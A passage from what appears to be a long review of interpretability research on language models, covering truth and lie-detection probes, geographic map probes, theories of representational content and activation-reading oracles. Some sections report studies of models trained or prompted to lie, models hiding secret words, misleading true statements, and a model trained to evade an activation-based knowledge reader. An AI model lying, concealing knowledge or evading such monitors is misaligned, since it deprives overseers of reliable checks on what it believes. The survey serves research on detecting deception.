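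In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Because she disliked capitalism, she had answered earlier questions about companies incorrectly and all others correctly. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and did well on everything else. Two simpler methods for grouping activations still mostly gave the right answers.

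The direction that seems to represent what Alice thinks may instead represent whether two labels in the prompt match. Each prompt with an explicit opinion contained one label for Alice's opinion and one for the speaker's, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" and "I think it is positive". A direction that recorded only whether these labels matched would give one half of every pair a high probability and the other half a low one. It would therefore satisfy both losses and appear to represent Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues say that their results can't exclude this.

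Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without adding distractions. On plain statements and their negations, their CCS probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, the probe gave the plain statements an average probability of 0.99 and the negations 0.01, so it had learned to detect "not", even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that removing the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair leaves the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

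More rules of logic would exclude some rivals but not all. The beliefs of a consistent character would obey the rules as well as the model's own beliefs would. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because predicting text from the internet requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Theories that tie content to function also face this problem, since training on text may have given a state the function of tracking what the writer of a passage takes to be true, which is usually but not always true.

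### Statements that separate the rivals

A better test needs statements for which the rival explanations predict different results. The largest pyramid by volume is at Cholula in Mexico, but most people would guess Egypt. With a surprising fact like this and a familiar one, we can write statements with every combination of three properties: being true, being widely believed, and ending in a word that is likely given the rest of the sentence.

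| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Peru. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Peru. | yes | yes | no |
| The largest pyramid is in Egypt. | no | yes | yes |
| The largest pyramid is in Mexico. | yes | no | no |
| The largest pyramid is not in Egypt. | yes | no | yes |
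| The largest pyramid is not in Mexico. | no | yes | no |

We can add the fourth rival, what some character would say, by showing each statement twice, once after introducing a person who would assert it and once after a person who would deny it. This gives sixteen items. A probe that tracks only one of the four properties will agree with that property on all sixteen and with each of the others on eight. A probe for "true and widely believed" will agree with truth on twelve, with all four mistakes on true statements about the pyramid. Negated sentences are equally common in every column, so detecting "not" doesn't help either.

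A real test would need hundreds of such facts. Researchers would have to use the model itself to measure how likely each last word is, since a model trained on a lot of text about Cholula may assign a high probability to "Mexico". They would also have to choose surprising facts on which the model answers direct questions correctly, because otherwise its representation of what is true might match the common mistake. Even this set can't separate "true" from "true and verifiable".

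### Truth and likely text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran tests that correspond to the first four rows of the table. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions, and studied three Llama 2 models. For positive statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

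They also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes told true statements from false ones well on datasets where truth and likelihood were correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they weren't. The probes trained on truth must therefore have detected more than likelihood. Truth probes trained on both statements and their opposites transferred better to new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

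The results also help explain why earlier probes failed on negations. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along another that was nearly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents how closely two things are associated, as Beijing is with China. Close association is a sign of truth in "Beijing is in China" but of falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on positive statements can therefore easily pick up both truth and association. In the largest model, different kinds of statement came closer to sharing a single direction.

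To test for use, they took the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and added this difference to the activations for a new false statement. The prompt asked the model to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. If *D* is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect was

(*D* for shifted false statements − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

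An effect of 1 means that the model labelled the shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction found from statements about cities and their negations to false statements about Spanish translations had an effect of 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 toward FALSE. A standard linear probe classified the same statements about equally well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. This is another case where a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction it finds.

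The direction for likely text, however, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they note that truth and likelihood were correlated at 0.95 on the positive Spanish statements used in the test. The interventions therefore separate truth from likelihood less well than the probes do, and repeating them on negated translations would be a better test. The study does not separate truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because they deliberately chose uncontroversial facts.

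### Lies on instruction and lies from training

All of these studies used models that are now several generations old, but the method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, uses Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe to measure what a model knows. It pairs a question with each of four possible answers and selects the answer with the highest truth score. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences of topic, but a popular misconception could still score highest. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to several assumptions behind such probes and propose one with more than two classes. A two-class probe has to label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it.

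Most recent work tests whether probes can detect lies, which requires a definition of lying that researchers can apply without already knowing what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. It also tests each probe on kinds of lies the probe wasn't trained on.

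*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a second language model that reads the reasoning the first one writes out before answering (its chain of thought). Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models when prompts told or tempted the models to lie.

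Cooney also trained 13 models to give false answers, and checked from their chains of thought that they believed the opposite of what they said. According to *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained to lie don't meet this standard. Both activation probes and the output classifier did much worse on the new models. Only the judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). This was partly because Cooney had selected models whose chains of thought revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

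The drop may have occurred because a prompt that asks for a lie gives a probe something else to detect. The model has to represent the instruction or the role it is playing, and a probe that tracks either would do well on prompted lies but worse on lies that come from training. The study's summary of results doesn't establish this, but it would be the same kind of confusion as that between truth and Alice's opinion.

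A truth probe can also classify every statement correctly and still miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. For example, a seller who knows that a car's brakes are faulty might say only that the engine is new. A probe that correctly marks this statement as true would not detect the deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

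### Believing, wanting and supposing

Even a state that means *true*, or something close to it, might not be a belief. A model can represent that a war has started because it believes this, wants it, or was asked to suppose it. These are *propositional attitudes*, different relations that a system can have to the same proposition. Chalmers argues that safety depends on telling them apart, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. Finding the right concepts is not enough either, because *kill* and *humans* appear in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

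Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability*, which would explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, and names *thought logging* as its long-term challenge. A thought logger would use facts about a network's computations, and about its surroundings where they matter, to list the network's attitudes over time. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

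A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, which a network would carry in its activations, and not the many inactive ones stored in its weights. The project also doesn't depend on settling whether networks have minds. A thermostat has something like a goal and a representation of the temperature, and Chalmers is willing to count these as attitudes in a broader sense.

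Existing methods supply parts of a log of a model's beliefs and goals. Chalmers describes work from 2024 by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each proposition. A sparse autoencoder could log active concepts, but it doesn't show how they combine. A chain of thought comes in whole sentences and may state goals, but it often misreports the reasons for an answer. Probes apply most naturally to beliefs, because researchers can label statements as true or false but have no comparable way to label a model's goals.

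For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state mostly matches the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to get them right.
- *Coherence*: the state respects logical relations, such as the one between a statement and its negation.
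- *Uniformity*: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it determines what to output.

The last criterion guards against probes that are accurate but don't track what the model believes. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing whatever the uncle says, but these aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he acts on his own forecasts when he buys shares. Similarly, training a probe on correct labels rewards it for being right even where the model is wrong, so it may extract truths that the model doesn't accept.

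The directions that Marks and Tegmark found in the larger models meet these criteria fairly well for simple facts. They are accurate, they transfer between topics, and they affect how the model labels statements as true or false when it is prompted to do so. It is less clear that they guide the model's output when it isn't prompted to judge a statement. The criteria also don't clearly separate belief from supposition. In a story where Paris is in Japan, a state that stood for *true in this story* could be coherent, work for every subject and guide the output. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking which states change when a prompt introduces a supposition and which stay the same.

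Herrmann and Levinstein want their criteria to pick out states that play a belief-like role and are also useful to researchers. A state that played the right role but that nobody could decode would fail, so the criteria partly concern how to recognise a belief, as well as what makes a state one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* holds that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and it finds the evidence for these in language models suggestive but inconclusive.

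### When the probe and the output disagree

Suppose a model writes that the largest pyramid is in Egypt, and a truth probe gives the sentence a low score. At first, the developer can conclude only that the activation resembles those for false statements in the probe's training data. The probe may be unreliable on this kind of sentence, or the score may be close to its threshold. To check, the developer can test the probe on similar statements that distinguish truth from other properties it might be detecting. The developer can also test whether shifting the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's answer about whether the statement is true.

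If the probe passes, there is reasonable evidence that the model has information that contradicts its statement, but this isn't enough to make the statement a lie. A model produces text one token at a time and can start a sentence that it can't finish correctly. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, GPT-4 continued "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest. The activations might mark such a sentence as false only once it is complete. The model could also be writing fiction, playing a character or following an instruction to answer wrongly. Asking the same question in other contexts helps to distinguish these cases from lies, because a slip or a role should not appear in every context.

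To call the statement a lie, the developer also needs evidence that the model was trying to make someone believe it. A truth probe doesn't provide this evidence because it doesn't measure the model's goals. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. The developer can still act before that question is answered, for instance by withholding the statement and checking whether it is true.

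Agreement between the probe and the output is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may be sincerely wrong, its statement may be true but misleading, or it may have learned to hide what it knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model to evade its own method of reading knowledge from activations, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks.

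## Maps of the world in models trained only on text

A truth probe only has to sort statements into two groups. A probe for location has to put thousands of cities, lakes and buildings in the right positions relative to one another. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained such probes on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that had learned from text alone. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes on places left out of training with

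*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average location. The probes scored 0.881 on the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.896 on the 13-billion model and 0.911 on the 70-billion model. A probe with a hidden layer raised the last score only to 0.926. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the best linear score was 0.359. Similar probes on the largest model predicted when historical figures died (0.835) and when songs, films and books came out (0.885).

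Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, to find out whether the model uses the information the probe extracts. Setting one such neuron to different values changed the decade that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Setting another to zero worsened predictions most in passages such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word was "Europe". These neurons affect what the model writes about dates and regions, but the experiments don't test whether it uses a map.

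### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a rival explanation for their result. Suppose the model has a feature for each country, with *g*ₖ equal to 1 for places in country *k* and 0 for all others. If *L*ₖ is the country's average latitude, a linear probe can predict latitude as

*L*₁*g*₁ + *L*₂*g*₂ + …

This puts every French town in the middle of France. The model would record only which country a place is in, and the probe would learn the countries' locations from the coordinates the researchers gave it.

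Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a predictor given only each place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the probes on Llama 2. A high probe score therefore can't rule out that the probe is only picking up each place's country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the country explanation by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself. For the largest model, this error was normally about 7%, and it rose to 16% for places in the missing countries. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong coordinates. This is some evidence against the country explanation, but features for larger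 regions could produce the same result.

A later test by Barenholtz is more convincing. Barenholtz took the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model, removed everything that a linear method could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's predictions still correlated with where places lie within their countries, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the activations must contain more than which country each place is in.

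### Geography from word counts

The geography might still come from the words that appear near a place's name. Places in the same region share languages, weather and neighbours, so people use similar words when they write about them. Static word vectors record only these patterns. Each word has one list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it, and no network adjusts the list to the context. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that static vectors often predicted the coordinates of cities at least as well as small language models did.

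Barenholtz trained probes on static vectors for the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. One version averaged the vectors of the words in a place's name. Another used a vector for the place's Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article and on the articles linked with it.

| What the probe reads | *R*² for latitude | *R*² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
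| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors have an advantage over a language model because each belongs to a known place, while the model has to identify which place a name refers to. Even so, they show that a probe can score 0.79 without any processing of context. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. A probe can estimate coordinates by combining many weak cues like these. Llama 2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors', so it has information that they lack. Barenholtz can't tell whether that information is a richer record of word associations or something more like a map.

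Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts should produce a map in the first place. They compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

Static word vectors learn to make the product **w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ close to *M*ᵢⱼ. Suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and equals cos(30°(*i* − *j*)) for months number *i* and *j*. By a standard identity,

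cos(30°*i* − 30°*j*) = cos 30°*i* cos 30°*j* + sin 30°*i* sin 30°*j*

so the vectors **w**ᵢ = (cos 30°*i*, sin 30°*i*) give exactly the right products. These vectors are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, and researchers do find the months arranged in a circle in language models. Real associations need additional, shorter waves. When association depends on distance across a map, the vectors contain waves that run across the map, and Karkada and colleagues prove for an idealised grid that a linear probe can combine these waves to recover the coordinates.

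The months still formed a circle after all co-occurrences between months were removed from the statistics, because many other words are also associated with particular seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months.

The waves also make another of Barenholtz's results harder to interpret. When the probes predicted locations on a continent left out of their training, all of them, including the one on Llama 2, did worse than guessing the average location. Probes would fail this way on a model that stored only a list of regions, but they might also fail on a model with a good map, because a combination of waves that fits Europe and Asia need not give the right coordinates across the Atlantic.

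Studies of colour have had similar results. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared activations for 18 English colour terms with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances correspond to how different colours look to people. They checked, for instance, whether "violet" is closer to "purple" than to "olive" in both. On a scale where 1 means the two similarity rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated, BERT scored at most 0.26 and static vectors 0.23. A linear map from the activations to the colours scored 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for static vectors, after they subtracted its score on randomly shuffled colours.

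*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses human colour space only as a reference for measuring the geometry that text produces, and does not assume that a model trained on text should match human vision. It is sensible to read the earlier results this way too, since much of the match is already present in word counts.

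### Structural theories of content

According to structural theories, a set of states can represent a domain because relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites studies of colour and direction as evidence that language models meet this condition. The best-known biological example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell responds to a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

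The mirroring is a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves relations. Let *R* be a relation among states, *R*′ a relation among things in the world, and *f* a mapping that assigns one of those things to each state. Following Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, we can call *f* a homomorphism if, for every pair of states *a* and *b*,

*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

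Suppose a model's activations for Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo score 2.4, 1.9, 0.7 and −0.3 along some direction. Let *R* be "scores higher than" and *R*′ be "is further north than". Whenever one activation scores higher than another, its city is further north, so the mapping from activations to cities is a homomorphism. If Berlin's activation scored 0.5, the mapping would not be a homomorphism, because Rome's activation would score higher than Berlin's although Rome is further south.

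If we added an activation for "Roma" that also scores 0.7 and mapped it to Rome, the mapping would still be a homomorphism but not an isomorphism, which requires a different city for each state. Mallory used to define structural representation in terms of isomorphism but now accepts that homomorphism is better, because there is no reason a system shouldn't have two states for the same thing.

The main objection to structural theories is that mappings like this are too easy to find. We can pair any four stones of different weights with four cities, the heaviest with Oslo, the next with Berlin, and so on southward. "Is heavier than" then mirrors "is further north than", but the stones don't represent the cities. More generally, for any two sets of the same size, we can pair their members however we like and then define *R* to hold between two members of one set exactly when *R*′ holds between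 their partners in the other.

Researchers who train map probes have less freedom than this. They have to pair the activation for "Oslo" with Oslo, and the probe has to work on places left out of its training. Random scores would put four such places in the correct order from north to south one time in 24, and ten places about one time in 3.6 million. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, similarly replies to the objection that the match is not trivial, because the measure of similarity between activations is fixed in advance. Søgaard adds that the match is at best a homomorphism and so avoids the problems with isomorphisms, but this doesn't help, because a homomorphism is easier to find than an isomorphism.

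Fixing the pairing in advance also means that structure alone doesn't determine what an activation is about. Researchers pair an activation with Oslo because the word "Oslo" produced it, so its content depends partly on what caused it. Ruling out coincidence also isn't enough to establish representation, because a successful map probe shows that a researcher can decode a structure from the activations, but not whether the model uses that structure.

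### Using the map

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, replies to the objection by following Shea in requiring the system to exploit the structure. Later processing must respond to the relations among the states, which Williams calls causal sensitivity, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations mirror the ones in the world (success relevance).

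Shea uses the colour of neurons as an example of a structure that fails the requirement of causal sensitivity. Small differences in hue among someone's neurons might happen to mirror some relation in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue. As an example that fails the requirement of success relevance, Williams imagines a frog whose neural states happen to be arranged like asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between those states, the positions of the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

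Mallory argues that attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, lets a network exploit relations between activations. For activations **a** and **b** at two tokens, a part of the network called an attention head computes

(*Q***a**)·(*K***b**)

where *Q* and *K* are matrices learned in training. The result determines how much information passes from one token to the other. Products of this kind are closely related to distances, because

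|**a** − **b**|² = |**a**|² + |**b**|² − 2**a**·**b**

If all activations have the same length, a larger dot product means a smaller distance, so an attention head could respond to how close the activations for Oslo and Berlin are. According to Mallory, older recurrent networks have no operation for this, because they compress everything they have read into a single activation. Mallory calls a system's format analogue if its states are arranged like the things they stand for, but counts this as structural representation only if some operation acts on the relations between the states.

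This argument shows that a transformer could use distances on an internal map, but not that any model does. The matrices *Q* and *K* might discard the directions that carry latitude and longitude. Also, a head can compare two cities only when both appear in the text.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted a vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. They then added this vector to activations for other countries, which led to "Beijing" for China, for instance. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that the model may be applying the offset between a country and its capital, but stresses that sensitivity to distances between activations would need separate evidence.

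Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing whether a model uses a map. They adjusted the activations for city names in a small model, GPT-Neo, so that a probe's reading moved towards or away from the true coordinates, then asked the model to name each city's country. Moving the reading away cut accuracy to nearly zero, but moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. They suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could. The large drop is weak evidence that the model uses location, because 80 steps of adjustment could damage much else in the activations.

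Chen and colleagues also adjusted the activation for Tokyo so that the probe's reading moved towards Buenos Aires. This raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, as one would expect if the activation carried a location. But the shift was too small to change the answer. The scores also came from a classifier they trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own predictions.

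### Cities or the words for them

Even if a model uses the structure that a map probe finds, its states might be about place names rather than places. Word statistics mirror geography, so anything that mirrors the statistics also mirrors geography. This resembles the problem of the horse and the light on the retina, because text about Oslo comes between the city and the model's state. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns from patterns in the signals to imitate one of the people talking, but it has no way to connect "coconut" with coconuts.

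Williams separates the two answers with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone writes about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining rewards only predicting text, so Williams argues that Chen and colleagues should have measured GPT-Neo's success by whether its answers were probable, not whether they were true. Later training on human ratings of honesty can give a model a task in which truth matters.

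A model trained only to predict text could still represent real places rather than word statistics. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from where places really are and then adjust its answer. Williams proposes an experiment that could detect this. Researchers would rearrange a model's activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, do the same for the word statistics, and compare the effects on the model's predictions. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If the model relies on the real relation, matching that more closely should improve its predictions more than matching the word statistics does. Chen and colleagues changed only the match with real locations, so their results don't allow this comparison.

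A similar test for maps would need places whose associations in text misrepresent their location, as Barenholtz recommends. Cayenne, in French Guiana, is in South America but has French institutions and uses the euro. If the model's states only record associations, they should tend to put Cayenne too close to France, and editing the states to strengthen those associations should improve the model's predictions more than correcting the location does. If the states are about places, correcting the location should help more, including with questions about distances between cities that people rarely mention together.

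The result about the months does not settle whether the model's state is about the world or about text. The circle survived the removal because the season affects how people use many words. One could argue that the state therefore tracks the season itself, the common cause of these patterns, but the circle would survive just as well if the state were about the overall pattern of words.

Søgaard is more confident than Williams that language models represent more than relations between words. Inferential semantics concerns relations between expressions, such as the one that lets us infer "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car", while referential semantics concerns relations between expressions and things. Søgaard argues that language models have both, because simple mappings can align their word spaces with those of other languages and with the activations of image models, sometimes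 without any matched examples. Søgaard calls referential semantics weak when it connects words to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself.

Søgaard and Williams both accept Shea's requirement that a system exploit the structure, and both cite Merullo and colleagues. Søgaard takes their work as evidence that models use the geometry of their activations, and adds that models perform better when their spaces more closely match other languages or databases of facts. Williams treats it as a hint about one relation and leaves the general question open.

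The evidence so far supports Williams's caution. Better training could improve both a model's performance and its match with other spaces without the match causing the performance. English and Spanish word spaces could line up because people use both languages to write about the same world, even if the states in each model were only about words.

Søgaard treats structure as a natural way to fix the content of colour words, but holds that proper names such as "Oslo" more naturally get their reference from a chain of speakers that leads back to the thing named. A model might therefore have a state about Oslo because its training text came from people who used the name for that city, even if a probe showed the city in the wrong place. The position on the map would then be something the model gets right or wrong about Oslo, and wouldn't determine which city the state is about.

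## Models that describe other models' activations in words

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English, so that they wouldn't need to train a new probe for every question. They called this task LatentQA. Here, the *reader* is the model that answers the questions, and the *target* is the model whose activations it receives.

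Training a reader requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, but nobody has a list of what a model's activations represent. Pan and colleagues therefore based the answers on the text that the target was processing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which a user asks the target for a paradox involving quantum mechanics. The reader is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. Training makes the reader more likely to give that answer when it receives the activations and the question, so it rewards the reader for describing the text, whether or not the answer also describes what the target does with the text.

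### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied data. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a row of question marks as placeholders, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations, **v**, to the oracle's own activation **h** at each placeholder, after scaling **v** to the same length as **h**:

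**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| **v**/|**v**|

The oracle's remaining layers then run as usual and produce an answer. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA pairs, yes-or-no questions about properties such as the sentiment or truth of a text, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. Researchers can make examples for the last task from any text, without labels.

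Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers asked each copy for its secret, recorded its activations while it gave a harmless reply, and asked the oracle a single question. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way.

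### Answers that the text alone would give

A reader can give a correct answer without learning anything about the target beyond its input. If the activations reveal that the input mentions the United States, the reader can answer a question about the country's currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) tested this on six kinds of question that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 the input text and the question, with no activations. It got 64% right on average, the same as a reader trained on LatentQA. When they repeated the test with Ministral, the model given only the text got 68% and the reader got 61%. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a reader has learned more about the target than its input.

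They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, which researchers call *text inversion*, and then had Llama 3 answer from the reconstruction. Llama 3 named 82% of currencies and 76% of athletes' sports correctly, compared with 78% and 83% for the reader on activations from the same layer. So a reader could get most of these answers right by recovering the text and then answering as any language model would.

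To test whether a reader's answers reflect what the target has learned or what the reader itself has learned, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. They then gave the target text that named a person without stating the facts. When the facts matched the associations of each person's name, the reader got 72% of home countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3% right, and its answers fitted the original associations better than what the target had learned. When the names and facts were fantasy, it scored 0% on all six questions. In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained the reader, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. The reader still gave these facts as answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question.

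The reader may have scored zero because a person's name alone barely brings the facts into the activations, rather than because the reader missed them. On a version of the fantasy data with ten or fewer possible answers per question, linear probes scored only 18% to 38%. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence against the reader, because a reader that reported only what was in the activations would have scored zero.

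Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their own invented people. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The text contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain these answers. Part of the gain could still come from better guessing, since an oracle that has learned to give short, common answers will sometimes name the right food by luck.

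### Better questions for oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, in other tests, the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in a test of this kind were too generic to check.

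*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the poor scores came from how researchers measured performance. On a test for flattery, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a relatively higher score when "Yes" was correct. Given one random case where the correct answer was "Yes" and one where it was "No", the oracle ranked them correctly 83% of the time.

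They also had a language model write training questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. The model split the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that the first part's activations might answer but its text would not easily answer. These questions, together with activations from five layers and some smaller changes, raised the score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. On one task, an oracle had to explain why the target, Qwen3-8B, was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Even the original oracle did this better than Qwen3-8B did from the full text, as long as the oracle received activations from the last 50 tokens rather than only the last one.

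Asking the same question several times also helps. On a Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight in ten answers agreed in 19.4% of cases, and the agreed answer was right in 94.3% of those. However, agreement doesn't protect against a bias shared by all the answers, since an oracle that always falls back on the same association will give the same answer each time.

A newer oracle, described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), receives activations from every layer of the target model at the corresponding layers of its own. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether training a reader is necessary. They gave a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations, each with the passage it came from, and tools for adding, subtracting and projecting activations. Without seeing the target's input,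 their system beat an activation oracle at finding the main concepts in an activation and at extracting secrets. It also returns the passages it relied on, so a person can check whether they support the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built the most prominent successor, an autoencoder whose internal code is English text. Its main training requires no questions and answers. One copy of the target model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation **a** into a few short paragraphs *z*. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, turns the paragraphs back into an activation **â**(*z*). Training reduces the average reconstruction error, |**a** − **â**(*z*)|², which is also the first term of a sparse autoencoder's loss.

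The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its text gives a closer reconstruction. This training doesn't require the text to make sense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same scale as the *R*² of the map probes.

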